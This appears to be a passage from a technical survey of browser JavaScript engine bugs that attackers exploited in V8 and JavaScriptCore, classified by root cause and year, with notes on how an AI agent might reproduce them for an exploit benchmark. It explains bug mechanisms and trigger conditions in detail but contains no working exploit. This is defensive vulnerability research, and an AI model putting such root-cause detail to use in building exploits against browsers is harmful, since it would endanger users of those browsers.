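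Developers can make the engine check itself so that bugs cause failures sooner. V8's engineers have worked on a feature that inserts type checks into compiled code, so that a wrong range causes an immediate failure during testing. Mozilla added a simple check for unexpected side effects to Firefox's engine, and it found another bug, though it had no security consequences. Groß suggests a similar detector for maps that V8 deprecates by mistake. Another approach is differential fuzzing, which runs the same script in two ways, such as interpreted and compiled, and compares the results.

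Defenders have a harder time because they see the attacker's script but not the compiler's state. Groß notes that the code that triggers CVE-2020-16009 only creates objects and reads or writes their properties, as most web pages do.

An AI agent faces some of the same difficulty. ExploitGym provides an input that triggers each bug, but for a compiler bug that input may produce only a wrong number. The agent then has to work out which later optimisation relied on it.

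### Count by class and year

The table counts the bugs above that attackers have used, plus CVE-2021-21224, which Kaspersky suspects they used. It groups the bugs by the year in their CVE numbers. The causes given for the two bugs from 2026 are provisional.

| Class | 2017 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side-effect modelling | 1 | – | 1 | – | – | – | 2 |
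| Range analysis, including number conversion | – | 2 | – | 2 | – | – | 4 |
| Dependencies | – | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 3 |
| Type inference | – | – | – | 1 | – | 2 | 3 |
| Omitted objects and writes | – | – | – | – | 1 | – | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 13 |

A dash in the table means only that none of these 13 bugs belongs there. The table does not cover 2018 or 2023 to 2025, but attackers may have used compiler bugs in those years. CVE-2025-5419, CVE-2025-10585 and CVE-2025-13223 have no class here because they were not examined. CVE-2026-11645 and CVE-2026-87491 are missing because their causes are unknown, and either could be a compiler bug.

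The yearly figures are too small to show a trend, and the totals depend heavily on the attacker from 2020, who accounts for both side-effect bugs and two of the four range errors. Without those four bugs, the period up to 2022 would contain three dependency bugs, two number conversion bugs, one type inference bug and one omitted-object bug. The classes most familiar from competitions would then look much less important, because the number conversion bugs would be the only range errors left, and neither comes from the rules that calculate ranges.

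## Exploited V8 bugs in garbage collection, parsing and the runtime

Attackers have also exploited parts of V8 that run whether or not a compiler has optimised the script, including the garbage collector, the parser, the built-in functions and the code that connects V8 to the rest of the browser. Bugs in these parts have little in common with one another. Someone who has studied one range error can follow the next fairly quickly, but that knowledge helps little with a collector that stops too early or a function that gets the wrong number.

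### A garbage collector that stopped too early

A garbage collector normally finds live objects by following pointers from other live objects. JavaScript's `WeakMap` complicates this because it stores values under object keys without keeping those keys alive. If the rest of the program loses every reference to a key, no script can look up its value, so the collector may discard the entry. But while the map and the key are both alive, the value must stay alive too.

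The collector therefore can't always settle an entry the first time it examines it. A key that looks dead may turn out to be alive once the collector reaches another object that points to it. Marking one value as alive may lead to a second key, whose value leads to a third. V8 handles this in rounds, and Mo, in *CVE-2021-37975*, describes three steps in each:

1. V8 goes through the weak-map entries it has found so far. If an entry's key is marked as alive, V8 marks the value and adds it to a list of objects to visit. It sets the other entries aside for the next round.
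2. V8 visits every object on the list and marks whatever those objects point to. If one of them is a weak map, V8 finds new entries.
3. V8 goes through the new entries as in step 1.

V8 repeated these rounds until steps 1 and 3 marked nothing new. This stopping condition left out step 2, which also marks objects. One of those objects may be the key of an entry that V8 set aside in step 1, and that entry then needs another check.

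Suppose a weak map stores the value V under the key K, and the only ordinary pointer to K is in an object A. A is a value in a second weak map, under a live key.

| Step | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | K is unmarked, so V8 sets V's entry aside | K is still unmarked, so V8 sets V's entry aside again |
| 2 | V8 finds the second weak map | V8 visits A and marks K |
| 3 | V8 marks A and adds it to the list | There are no new entries |

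Steps 1 and 3 of the second round marked nothing, so V8 stopped marking. By then K was alive but V was still unmarked, so V8 freed V. A script could still look up V under K and get a pointer to memory that V8 might already have reused.

The fix makes V8 start another round whenever step 2 has visited any object. In the example, step 1 of a third round finds K marked and marks V. The developers made a similar change in the code that marks objects while the script runs.

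GitHub reports that Google released the fix on 30 September 2021 and said that attackers were using the bug. Mo calls it a logic bug that results in a use-after-free, meaning that the program keeps using memory it has already freed.

Mo's test case contains only standard JavaScript, so the bug does not need a browser and should be reproducible in d8. But triggering it depends heavily on the state of the heap. The weak map's entries have to be in a suitable order, which is partly random, and marking on other threads makes a working test considerably more complicated. The test case runs in an endless loop. V8 has a setting that removes such randomness for testing, but it may fix the entries in an order in which the bug never appears. An AI agent could therefore understand the bug, write a correct test and still fail to trigger it. Mo thinks this bug was easier to find by reading the code than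 by fuzzing.

Mo knew of few other security bugs in the collector's logic. The most similar bug is CVE-2021-37977, which appears to be the same mistake with weak entries in Oilpan, a separate garbage collector in Chrome. Google fixed it at about the same time and knew of no attacks that used it. CVE-2022-1310, the missing write barrier that "osu-v8" reused, is in the same class but is not among the exploited bugs.

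Tiszka explains that V8 has two kinds of garbage collection, a minor one called the scavenger and a major one called mark-compact. Like CVE-2021-37975, CVE-2021-4102, which the previous section placed under type inference, ends in a use-after-free. In CVE-2021-4102, compiled code failed to report a pointer, so the collector had no record that an object was in use and freed it. In CVE-2021-37975, the collector had all the information it needed but stopped before using it. An advisory might describe both bugs in the same words, but an engineer would fix CVE-2021-4102 in TurboFan and CVE-2021-37975 in the collector.

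### Parsing the same function twice

If a function has not run for some time, V8 may discard its bytecode to save memory and parse the source again when a script next calls the function. But V8 keeps some of the data that belongs to the old bytecode. Groß's *CVE-2022-4262* gives the example of the feedback vector, the table of slots where the interpreter records the maps it encounters.

V8 lays out those slots for the first version of the bytecode, so the second version has to be identical. If the second version had one fewer slot near the start, every later instruction would use a slot meant for a different instruction and misread its contents.

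Parsing the same text twice can give different results because the parser has more information the second time. Groß's example is `(a = 42) => a + 1`, a function whose parameter `a` has the default value 42. On the first pass, the parser reaches the equals sign before the arrow, so it can't yet determine whether the brackets contain an assignment or a function's parameters. On the second pass, V8 has already identified the text as a function, so the parser can treat the brackets as a parameter list from the start. The two passes therefore run slightly different code, which must give the same result for every valid program.

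In CVE-2022-4262, V8's two passes produced different bytecode. The bug arose when a parameter's default value was a class that computed a property's name by calling `eval`, which runs a string as code. The effect of `eval` depends on whether the surrounding code is in strict mode, a version of JavaScript with tighter rules that always applies inside a class. In strict mode, the variables that `eval` creates stay inside it, while in ordinary code they can appear in the surrounding function. The two passes treated the call differently, and the mismatch in bytecode meant that V8 could treat one kind of internal record as another. The fix makes both passes apply the correct mode.

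Google fixed the bug on 2 December 2022, after Clément Lecigne of its Threat Analysis Group reported it. Attackers had used it with three other bugs against Samsung devices. According to Groß, the V8 sandbox is designed to block the usual path from corruption to code execution for the vast majority of V8 bugs, including this one.

A fuzzer that runs each program briefly is unlikely to notice such a bug, because V8 must first discard the bytecode. V8 has two test settings that together compile every function twice immediately and crash if the results differ. A much shorter program exposes CVE-2022-4262 with these settings. V8's developers later turned both on automatically for fuzzing, and fuzzers then found other mismatches, though not all had security consequences. Groß also considers rebuilding the associated data whenever V8 parses a function again, which would address the whole class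 of bugs but slow V8 down and might introduce new bugs.

An analyst can trace the second exploited parser bug, CVE-2024-5274, from its advisory label to a cause. Google described it only as a type confusion in V8. According to SC Media's *Google patches fourth zero day this month eighth so far in 2024* (2024), Lecigne and Tiszka reported the bug on 20 May 2024 and Google announced the fix three days later. Rathi's *CVE-2024-5274 chromium-browser* (2024) links the bug to an issue number that also appears in a V8 commit, Guo's *Using FunctionParsingScope for parsing class static blocks* (2024).

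A static block is a part of a class that contains statements and runs once, when the script defines the class. The class may sit inside an expression that the parser cannot yet interpret, such as the brackets in Groß's example. While reading such an expression, the parser records details that it may have to reinterpret later. Guo explains in the commit message that static blocks should not inherit this information because they contain statements. The fix adds one line that gives each static block a fresh parsing state. The bug apparently came from wrongly assuming that the expression around a class cannot affect how the parser treats the statements inside it.

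The commit also turns a check that ran only in debug builds into one that runs in Chrome itself. V8 stores variables that inner functions need in numbered slots in an object called a context. The check stops the program if the parser has flagged a variable for storage in a context but has not marked it as used. If one pass marked the variable and another did not, the two could assign different slots to the variables after it. That would explain how the bug corrupts memory, but Guo does not describe how the passes came to differ, so this explanation is provisional even though the bug's class is confirmed.

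V8 still had such a mistake two years later in CVE-2026-0899, the unexploited bug that STAR Labs reconstructed from its fix. V8 creates two hidden functions for a class, one to set up each new object's fields and one for the static parts. It also numbers the functions in a script so that it can find them later. If a class mixes fields with static blocks, the order of the two hidden functions' numbers depends on which kind of member comes first. V8 kept no record of that order, so when it re-parsed one hidden function on its own, it gave some functions the wrong numbers. The fix records the order and reserves the other hidden function's number before parsing continues.

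The check that blocked STAR Labs compares the function V8 looks up by number with the one it expected, including where each begins and ends in the source. Because the check also runs in the release version, the mismatch causes a crash before an attacker can use it.

All three bugs involve classes, and the later two involve static blocks. This may be chance, but a class contains pieces of code that run at different times, and V8 sometimes has to parse one piece separately from the others. Each addition to class syntax creates another case where the passes must agree.

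Bugs of this kind can be triggered without a browser. STAR Labs reproduced CVE-2026-0899 in d8, and Groß's test for CVE-2022-4262 uses only JavaScript's own features. The bugs depend partly on the heap, because V8 must first discard the function's bytecode, usually during a garbage collection. After that, the parser fails in the same way every time, so these bugs are much more predictable than CVE-2021-37975.

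### Leaks of the hole

V8 uses an internal marker called the hole to represent a missing value. A script that obtains the hole can use it to make built-in functions misbehave if they give the marker their own special meaning. In CVE-2021-38003, the script obtained the hole while V8 was handling an error.

When a built-in function in V8 fails, it normally stores an exception in a shared field and signals the failure to its caller. V8 then fetches the exception from that field and passes it to the script's error-handling code. *CVE-2021-38003 The Hole Leak to RCE* (arzedlab, 2024) traces the bug to this process in `JSON.stringify`, which converts JavaScript objects to text. CIRCL's *CVE-2021-38003* reproduces a catalogue entry confirming that `JSON.stringify` could leak the hole to a script.

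V8 keeps the hole in the shared field when no exception is waiting. `JSON.stringify` could therefore probably signal a failure without having stored an exception, so V8 fetched the hole and gave it to the script. If so, V8's code wrongly relied on every reported failure coming with an exception. A fix would have to store the missing exception or stop reporting the failure. This explanation is provisional, but the bug's class, a leaked internal value, is fairly certain.

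STAR Labs' *TheHole New World* (2022) confirms that attackers used the bug. Google fixed it in October 2021 but did not publish the bug report until February 2022. The official record classifies the weakness as improper handling of exceptional conditions, which gives a useful hint about the cause. Such labels don't usually do that. CISA's title for the same bug mentions only memory corruption.

`JSON.stringify` is part of the language, so d8 is enough to reproduce the bug. The leak happens in the engine's ordinary code, without an optimising compiler, and there is no sign that it depends on the garbage collector's timing.

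Other built-in functions have had similar bugs. *The Hat Trick* (Wang, 2023) describes CVE-2022-4174, in which `Promise.any` leaked the hole. A researcher found that bug. Wang suggests looking for such leaks in newly implemented standard functions, which makes sense because their developers may not know every rule about internal values. Such a leak is also easy to imitate in a competition, as HITCON's "Hole" apparently does.

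CVE-2022-1364, from the previous section, also let a script receive the hole, but only because a compiler had left out an object. A table of bugs that leak the hole would include both CVE-2022-1364 and CVE-2021-38003, although their fixes have nothing in common.

CVE-2023-2033 is often a candidate for the same group, but its cause is less certain. Tenable's *CVE-2023-2033* gives the official description and links to CISA's catalogue of exploited bugs. The description is of a type confusion in V8, which Google fixed in Chrome 112. SentinelOne's *CVE-2023-2033* places the error in the function that attaches a stack trace to an object. According to SentinelOne, the function is meant for error objects and mishandles other kinds of object that a script passes to it.

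This can't be the full explanation, because the function is meant to accept ordinary objects too. Even if SentinelOne identified the right function, the account does not show that the hole leaked. The bug class of CVE-2023-2033 is therefore unconfirmed.

CVE-2025-6554 may have exposed the hole in a different way. V8 uses the hole to mark a `let` variable that has no value yet because its declaration hasn't run. Reading the variable too early should cause an error, so V8 adds a check before the read unless it can establish that the declaration has already run. If V8 wrongly left out this check, the script would receive the hole. Confirming that this happened in CVE-2025-6554 would require seeing the fix, so the bug counts as unconfirmed. If it did happen, the bug belongs under parsing and bytecode, because the earliest mistake would be in how V8 tracks when the variable has a value.

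### Properties supplied by the embedder

JavaScript on a web page can use objects that V8 does not define, such as the object that holds an element's style settings. Blink, the part of Chrome that displays pages, supplies these objects. For some of them it also supplies an interceptor, code that runs whenever a script reads or writes a property.

Google Project Zero's *CVE-2022-1096* describes a bug that can occur when a script assigns a value to a property that does not exist yet. V8 looks for the property, finds nothing and calls the interceptor. The interceptor may need to convert the value to text, and a script can supply its own code for that conversion. If that code adds the missing property, V8 still treats the property as missing after the interceptor returns, and adds it a second time.

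The object then has two properties with the same name, which V8's hidden classes are not designed to handle. Code that finds the first entry may rely on the value type recorded there, while other code updates the second entry.

The failed assumption is that the property's status stays the same while the interceptor runs. The fix calls a different function after the interceptor, one that correctly handles any changes the script has made. But it took V8's developers several attempts to apply this fix everywhere:

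| Bug | How the script reached the mistake | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2016-5128 | The interceptor of an embedded-content element | Reported by a researcher |
| CVE-2021-30551 | The same kind of element, when the property was on an object it inherits from | Exploited |
| CVE-2022-1096 | The style object, when the property belonged to the object itself | Exploited |
| CVE-2022-1232 | `Object.defineProperty` in place of an ordinary assignment | Variant left by the incomplete fix |

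The code that handles assignments had one branch for properties on an inherited object and another for properties of the object itself. The 2021 fix covered only the branch for inherited objects. Project Zero thinks the attackers probably found CVE-2022-1096 by reading that fix and trying the other branch. The second fix covered both branches, but `Object.defineProperty` uses a separate function, which had the same mistake.

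An attacker who works from a public fix starts with much more information than someone looking for an unknown bug. The fix shows which assumption failed, and the attacker only has to find other code that relies on it. This is closer to a CTF challenge with a supplied patch than the term "zero-day" suggests, although a competition patch introduces the bug, so competitors know there is one to find.

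Script code that runs at an unexpected moment is a much wider problem. Zero Day Engineering's *JavaScript Engines Vulnerability Research* (2024) lists several ordinary ways this can happen, including conversions, proxies and built-in methods that a script has replaced. In the competition challenge "MIP", a function made the same basic mistake by relying on old information about an array after a script's callback had run. Chrome can forbid scripts from running during critical operations, but Project Zero points out that developers must first identify every place that needs this protection.

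Both exploited bugs belong under embedder boundary, even though the missing check was in V8, V8's developers fixed it there, and Blink did nothing that V8 prohibited. The mistake appears only when a program other than V8 supplies an interceptor, and under the borderline rule, such bugs belong in this class.

For the same reason, these bugs need a browser. The standard d8 program has no web page and therefore no style objects or embedded content. An organiser could deliberately build a version of d8 that includes an object with an interceptor, but a collection of bugs selected because they work in ordinary d8 will contain none of this kind. The script's own code runs at a fixed point in the assignment, so the second property appears every time, regardless of timing.

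The browser can also create duplicate properties without an interceptor. GitHub's *Attack of the clones* (2024) describes how Chrome lets a website switch on an experimental feature while a page is running. In CVE-2021-30561, switching on WebAssembly's exception handling added a property called `Exception` to an object that might already have one. V8 checked for an existing property first, but a proxy could defeat that check. Although the bug involved a WebAssembly feature, WebAssembly's type system did not cause it. This bug is also absent from the exploited set.

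### Inline caches and WebAssembly types

An inline cache is safe only if it checks the same object it reads the property from. An ordinary access such as `obj.y` involves only one object. With `super.y`, which a class uses to reach a property of its parent, V8 starts the lookup on one object but uses another as the receiver, the value of `this`. A cache that checks the first object and then reads from the second will use the wrong layout.

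GitHub's *The Chromium super (inline cache) type confusion* (2022) describes CVE-2022-1134, a bug in the inline cache for `super`, and notes that this feature already had a history of exploitable bugs. The article's author reported the bug, and Google fixed it in Chrome 100. Under the coding scheme, a faulty inline cache belongs to the runtime class for layout records.

Inline caches are part of V8, so bugs in this class generally do not need a browser. A particular bug may still need one if it involves Blink's objects, which is why GitHub's article covers the interactions between V8 and Blink. Timing should rarely matter. A script usually has to repeat the same access several times to fill the cache, but a simple loop can do that.

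CVE-2023-3079, which attackers exploited in 2023, may be an inline-cache bug. Even confirming that would not show which assumption failed, because an inline cache can misread an object's layout or leak the hole, V8's internal marker for a missing value. The bug's class is unconfirmed until the fix is checked.

Another exploited bug, CVE-2024-0519, might involve layout records or a compiler. Google labelled it an out-of-bounds memory access. *CVE-2024-0519 RCA*, an unofficial preview page, attributes it to a race in one of V8's compilers, meaning an error that depends on which of two things happens first. On this account, the compiler checks that a property is constant, but the property stops being constant before the compiler uses that result. The page traces the problem to a shortcut for deleting an object's most recently added property.

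If the explanation is right, the bug depends on timing even though it doesn't need garbage collection to happen at a particular moment. Its class would depend on whether the shortcut left incorrect information behind or the compiler kept relying on correct information after it went out of date. An unofficial page is not enough to decide this, and the bug remains unconfirmed.

V8 verifies a WebAssembly module's types before running it, so the compiled code can omit checks that verification makes unnecessary. If V8 treats two different types as the same, a module can pass verification and still read a value as the wrong type. The same can happen when JavaScript passes a value to WebAssembly under the wrong type.

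CVE-2024-7971 is the main candidate for this class among the exploited bugs, but its advisory label, type confusion, fits almost every class. A fix that changed V8's type rules or the conversion at the boundary would confirm the assignment. If the fix instead corrected an ordinary mistake in a WebAssembly compiler, the bug would belong with the compiler bugs.

WebAssembly type bugs can usually be reproduced in d8, because it runs WebAssembly modules without a browser. A mistake in the verifier's rules should give the same result each time, whatever the state of the heap. An error that arises while V8 compiles code on another thread could be less predictable. Because the cause of CVE-2024-7971 is uncertain, the conditions needed to trigger it are uncertain too.

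### Count by class and year

The table includes the exploited bugs in this section and those that earlier sections did not classify. As before, the year comes from the CVE number.

| Class | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbage collection | 1 | – | – | – | – | – | 1 |
| Parsing and bytecode | – | 1 | – | 1 | – | – | 2 |
| Runtime: leaked internal value | 1 | – | – | – | – | – | 1 |
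| Embedder boundary | 1 | 1 | – | – | – | – | 2 |
| Runtime: layout records, including inline caches | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| WebAssembly types | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| Cause unpublished or unconfirmed | – | – | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 16 |

The ten bugs in the unconfirmed row are CVE-2023-2033, CVE-2023-3079, CVE-2024-0519, CVE-2024-7971, CVE-2025-5419, CVE-2025-6554, CVE-2025-10585, CVE-2025-13223, CVE-2026-11645 and CVE-2026-87491. Some have only an advisory label, and others have a plausible explanation not yet checked against the fix. Inline caches and WebAssembly types each have an obvious candidate among the ten, so their counts of zero do not show that attackers avoid those classes.

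The list is also incomplete. SC Media counted eight exploited Chrome zero-days in 2024 by 23 May, but the table has only three V8 bugs for the whole year. The eight may not all have been in V8.

Four of the six classified bugs should be reproducible in d8. The two embedder bugs, CVE-2021-30551 and CVE-2022-1096, need a browser. They share a root cause, so counting them as variants of one bug would leave five bugs, only one of which needs a browser.

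Including the 13 compiler bugs from the previous section, the set contains 29 exploited bugs. Six of them, or 21%, are known to come from outside the JavaScript compilers. If all ten unconfirmed bugs do too, the share is 16 of 29, or 55%. The V8 team's estimate of roughly half is within that range, but this set would match it only if most of the unconfirmed bugs turned out not to be compiler bugs.

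The uncertainty is mostly about recent bugs. All 16 bugs with CVE numbers from 2022 or earlier have a class, but only three of the 13 from 2023 onwards do. Of those three, only CVE-2024-5274 has a class confirmed by its fix.

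## Exploited JavaScriptCore bugs

Apple's advisories often name only WebKit, so an analyst first has to find out whether a bug was in JavaScriptCore, a step that V8 bugs don't require.

### Engine bugs and other WebKit bugs

JavaScriptCore is only one part of WebKit, which also lays out pages, handles cookies and keeps track of browsing history. The engine's code is in its own directory, `Source/JavaScriptCore`, so the files that a fix changes usually show whether a WebKit bug was in JavaScriptCore.

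CVE-2022-22620, a WebKit bug that attackers exploited, doesn't belong in the set because the mistake was in the code for browser history. Scripts can reach that code, since web pages can change their own history entries, but it isn't part of the JavaScript engine.

Two bugs from 2024, CVE-2024-44308 and CVE-2024-44309, are just as easy to mix up. The Linux distribution openSUSE lists their fixes side by side in its WebKit package. Only the first is an engine bug. Its fix, *webkit2gtk3-CVE-2024-44308.patch* (Liu, 2024), changes one of JavaScriptCore's compilers, while the second bug concerns cookie management.

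Third-party databases are inconsistent in how they label JavaScriptCore bugs. STAR Labs' *CVE-2024-44308* (2024) lists the component as WebKit but describes a mistake in JavaScriptCore. Rapid7's *OS X update for JavaScriptCore (CVE-2024-44308)* (2024) names the engine in its title. Filtering by component would therefore return different sets of bugs from different databases.

### The 2019 iPhone exploits

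In 2019, Project Zero analysed a collection of exploits that attackers had used against iPhones running iOS 10 to 12. Groß examined the seven that gave the attackers initial access through Safari. Each used a different JavaScriptCore bug. The delays in the table are calculated from his dates for the public fix and the iOS update.

| Bug | What went wrong | Days from public fix to iOS update | Class |
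|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2017-2505 | The engine wrote out of bounds in its own heap | 65 | Unknown |
| CVE-2017-7064 or a variant | The engine treated uninitialised memory as an array's contents | 92 | Unknown |
| WebKit bug 181867, possibly CVE-2018-4122 | A compiler missed a side effect | 69 (probable) | Side-effect modelling (provisional) |
| WebKit bug 185694 | A compiler missed a side effect | 54 (probable) | Side-effect modelling (provisional) |
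| CVE-2018-4438 | An array inherited from a proxy, which the engine did not expect | 40 | Layout records (provisional) |
| CVE-2018-4442 | The engine freed an object's property storage too early | 49 | Unknown |
| WebKit bug 191731, possibly CVE-2019-6217 | A compiler missed a side effect | 67 (probable) | Side-effect modelling (provisional) |

The classification of the three side-effect bugs is provisional because Groß identifies the kind of mistake but not the operation that the compiler handled incorrectly. He could not tell whether the attackers knew about this kind of bug before it became widely known around the start of 2018.

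CVE-2018-4438 let a script create an array that inherited from a proxy without the engine accounting for it. Compiled code then treated looking up a missing element as harmless, although the proxy could run the script's own code during the lookup. This was also a missed side effect, but under the rule for ties the root cause is the engine's earlier wrong assumption about the array, much as it was for the Firefox `pop` bug.

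For the three bugs with unknown causes, Groß describes the first memory error but not the assumption that led to it. The researcher lokihardt first reported all three. Those reports and the fixes are the obvious places to look for the causes.

The attackers' trigger for CVE-2017-2505 was almost identical to the regression test that WebKit's developers had published with the fix, and it also matched the original bug report. The fix and its test became public on 11 March 2017, but iPhone users didn't get the update until 15 May. The resemblance suggests that the attackers copied public material, though it doesn't show when. Groß says that for many of the seven exploits it is unclear whether the attackers used the bug as a zero-day or only after a fix had shipped.

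The attackers apparently kept the rest of their exploit and replaced the bug when they needed a new one. Groß estimates that someone with a working exploit for an older WebKit bug would need only a few days to swap in a new one. A public fix that took 40 days or more to reach iPhones gave them plenty of time.

Other vendors published less. According to Groß, Mozilla held back security fixes until shortly before a release and usually left out the tests, and Google had begun to omit JavaScript tests from some V8 fixes. He adds that even without the tests, a skilled reader can often work out how to trigger the bug from the changed code.

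### A property that changed during compilation

CVE-2024-23222 is a dependency bug, and the cause is clear from its fix. JavaScriptCore's equivalent of a V8 dependency is a watchpoint, which fires when the fact it covers changes.

*Deep dive and technical analysis of the Coruna exploit framework*, by littlelailo, describes two kinds of watchpoint. One fires when a script replaces a property's value, and the other fires when an object moves from one structure (JavaScriptCore's term for a hidden class) to another. A compiler can place the second kind only on a structure from which no move has been recorded yet, probably because the engine would otherwise discard compiled code too often.

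The faulty function decides whether a compiler may treat a property as a constant. Suppose the object can have structure S1 or S3. The function places replacement watchpoints on both and reads the property's current value. When the compiled code runs, it checks that the object has one of those structures. JavaScriptCore's developers assumed that any change to the value would either fire a watchpoint or make that check fail, but an object can also pass through a third structure, S2.

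| Event | Structure | Property's value | Does the engine notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The compiler reads the property | S1 | Old | – |
| The object changes structure | S2 | Old | No, because nothing watches for moves away from S1 |
| The script changes the property | S2 | New | No, because the replacement watchpoints cover only S1 and S3 |
| The object changes structure again | S3 | New | No |
| The compiled code runs | S3 | New | No, because S3 passes the check |

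The compiler's conclusions about the old value, including its type, now apply to the new one. If the types differ, the compiled code misreads the new value.

The fix reproduced by Robson (2024), in *webkit2gtk3-CVE-2024-23222.patch*, allows the optimisation in only two cases. The first is when the engine watches for moves away from every structure in the set, so it discards the compiled code when the object moves from S1 to S2. The second is when the set contains only one structure, so the value can't change without firing a watchpoint while the object keeps that structure. The developers first added another check at the end of compilation, then removed it because the single-structure rule made it unnecessary.

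The bug depends on timing, because the script has to change the object while a compiler runs on another thread. V8's CVE-2024-0519 has a similar dependence, according to the unofficial *CVE-2024-0519 RCA*. An anonymous person reported the V8 bug on 11 January 2024, and Apple released its fix for CVE-2024-23222 on 22 January. If the unofficial account is right, attackers had found nearly the same mistake in both engines at about the same time.

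Apple seems to have kept this fix private until users could install it, unlike its fixes of 2017 to 2019. The commit that littlelailo found in WebKit's public repository is dated 25 January, three days after the iOS update, although a commit's date does not prove when it became public.

### A register reserved too late

CVE-2024-44308 was a bug in the DFG, one of JavaScriptCore's optimising compilers. A compiler has to track what is in each register, one of the small number of storage locations a processor uses for calculations. The DFG did this incorrectly when it generated code for writing to arrays of fixed-size integers.

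Such code has a fast path for ordinary cases and a slow path for unusual ones. The compiler reserved a register after the point where the slow path branches off. Reserving a register can require extra instructions, such as saving its old contents, and a program that takes the slow path presumably skips them. The compiler would still generate the later code as if they had run. In the commit message, Liu says only that taking the slow path leaves "an incorrect global state". The compiler had broken the rule in the fix's title, which is not to allocate a register after a slow path.

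STAR Labs links the extra register to arrays whose underlying memory can grow or shrink, and whose length therefore takes more work to determine. According to Apple, as quoted by Rapid7, attackers may have exploited the bug on Intel-based Macs.

None of the existing classes fits this bug, because the compiler would have produced faulty machine code even if its conclusions about types, ranges and side effects had all been correct. The count below therefore adds a code generation class, where the failed assumption is that the compiler's record of the registers is correct on every path through the code.

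### Bugs in Coruna and DarkSword

In March 2026, Google described two collections of iPhone exploits that several groups of attackers had used. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) covers the larger one, a kit of 23 exploits for iOS 13 to 17.2.1. Google first captured parts of it in February 2025, when a surveillance company's customer was using it. A suspected Russian espionage group used it on Ukrainian websites that summer, and by the end of the year a financially motivated group operating from China was using it on many fake websites.

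Five of the 23 exploits attack WebKit to gain the ability to read and write memory:

| Name in the kit | iOS versions attacked | CVE | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| buffout | 13 to 15.1.1 | CVE-2021-30952 | Unknown |
| jacurutu | 15.2 to 15.5 | CVE-2022-48503 | Unknown |
| bluebird | 15.6 to 16.1.2 | None | Unknown |
| terrorbird | 16.2 to 16.5.1 | CVE-2023-43000 | Unknown |
| cassowary | 16.6 to 17.2.1 | CVE-2024-23222 | Property changed during compilation |

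Each exploit starts working where the previous one stops, as in the 2019 collection. Google's table doesn't give the bugs' causes or show which were in JavaScriptCore. Only CVE-2024-23222 has a fix that confirms both its cause and that it was in JavaScriptCore. littlelailo notes that very little is public about the kit's vulnerabilities. Google expects to publish root-cause analyses and warns that it may revise some of the CVE numbers.

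The other four therefore stay out of the engine count for now, but they do count as exploited. According to The Hacker News' *Coruna iOS Exploit Kit Uses 23 Exploits* (2026), CISA added CVE-2021-30952 and CVE-2023-43000 to its catalogue on 5 March 2026. bluebird has no CVE number, so a search of CVE records would miss it, along with WebKit bug 185694 from the earlier iPhone exploits.

The second collection, DarkSword, attacks iOS 18.4 to 18.7. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) lists six vulnerabilities, two of them in JavaScriptCore. Another, CVE-2025-14174, is in Google's graphics component ANGLE, so it isn't an engine bug even though a web page can reach it. DarkSword uses it to move from Safari's renderer into the process that handles graphics.

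### An array created in the wrong state

The older of DarkSword's two engine bugs, CVE-2025-31277, involves a condition that JavaScriptCore's developers call "having a bad time". Arrays inherit from a few standard objects, which normally have no numbered elements. If a script adds some, reading a missing array element may run the script's code. The engine's fast array storage is then unsafe, so all arrays have to use a slower form.

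STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-31277* (2025) traces the bug to a function that creates arrays quickly, for example to hold the results of a text search. The function didn't check for the bad-time condition, so it could create an array in the fast form even when that condition held. The fix adds the check, and the engine now uses the slower form in that case.

Google calls this a "JIT optimization/type confusion bug", but the fix changes only a function in the engine's runtime code. The first mistake was creating an array whose form broke the engine's rule, though compiled code may have misread that array later. The bug therefore belongs under layout records.

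Apple fixed the bug in July 2025, and Google first saw DarkSword in use in November. Google lists the bug as one that attackers did not exploit as a zero-day.

### A write barrier lost where two branches meet

CVE-2025-43529, the newer of the two, was a zero-day. Like V8's compilers, the DFG omits write barriers for new objects when it can. It tracks which objects have escaped, meaning that the garbage collector may already depend on write barriers to detect changes to them.

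Suppose a function creates object A on one branch and object B on another, then stores whichever it created in the variable `x`. The compiler represents `x` with a phi node, an entry in its internal program that stands for a value that can come from more than one branch. If the function makes `x` available to other code, the object in `x` has escaped.

According to STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-43529* (2025), the compiler marked only the phi node as escaped and still treated A and B as private. It could then omit the write barrier when the function later stored a reference in one of them, so the garbage collector could free an object still in use. The fix follows the phi node back to every object that can reach it and marks them all as escaped. STAR Labs inferred some details of the attack, such as which object the attackers caused the engine to free, but the code change confirms the cause of the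 bug.

This bug is in the compiler, but it is classed as a garbage collection bug. The compiler had the correct types but left out a write barrier because it was wrong about which objects had escaped. V8's CVE-2021-4102 also lost a write barrier, in that case because the compiler was wrong about a value's type.

### Three bugs that are harder to place

CVE-2022-42856 and CVE-2023-41993 are likely JavaScriptCore bugs that attackers exploited, but their classes are unconfirmed. Apple describes the first only as type confusion. Both need the same analysis as the bugs above, starting with the code that fixed them.

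Notes by the researcher shxdow on CVE-2023-32439 discuss the bug's mechanism and quote the commit message for the fix, but they don't establish that attackers used the bug. The count therefore excludes it. An analyst would have to confirm its use in attacks from Apple's advisory or CISA's catalogue before adding it.

The DFG labels each operation by the kind of information it reads, and uses the labels to determine when it can reuse an earlier result. An operation that steps through an object's properties in a loop could receive the same label as one that checks whether an object has an element at a given index. The compiler could presumably mistake the result of one for that of the other. The fix gives one of them its own label. If the bug does qualify, it probably belongs under type inference, because the two results were never interchangeable.

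### How the bugs compare with V8's

JavaScriptCore is structured much like V8. STAR Labs' *Step by Step Walkthrough of CVE-2022-32792* (2022) lists an interpreter and three JIT compilers, Baseline, DFG and FTL. Baseline translates bytecode almost directly, as V8's Sparkplug does, while DFG and FTL optimise more heavily.

The two sets of exploited bugs are most alike in their dependency bugs. JavaScriptCore allows a move watchpoint on a structure only if the structure meets almost the same condition as V8's stable maps. V8's CVE-2021-30632 and Apple's CVE-2024-23222 both arose because the developers had not accounted for everything that could happen when a layout was not stable. Missed side effects and lost write barriers also occur in both sets.

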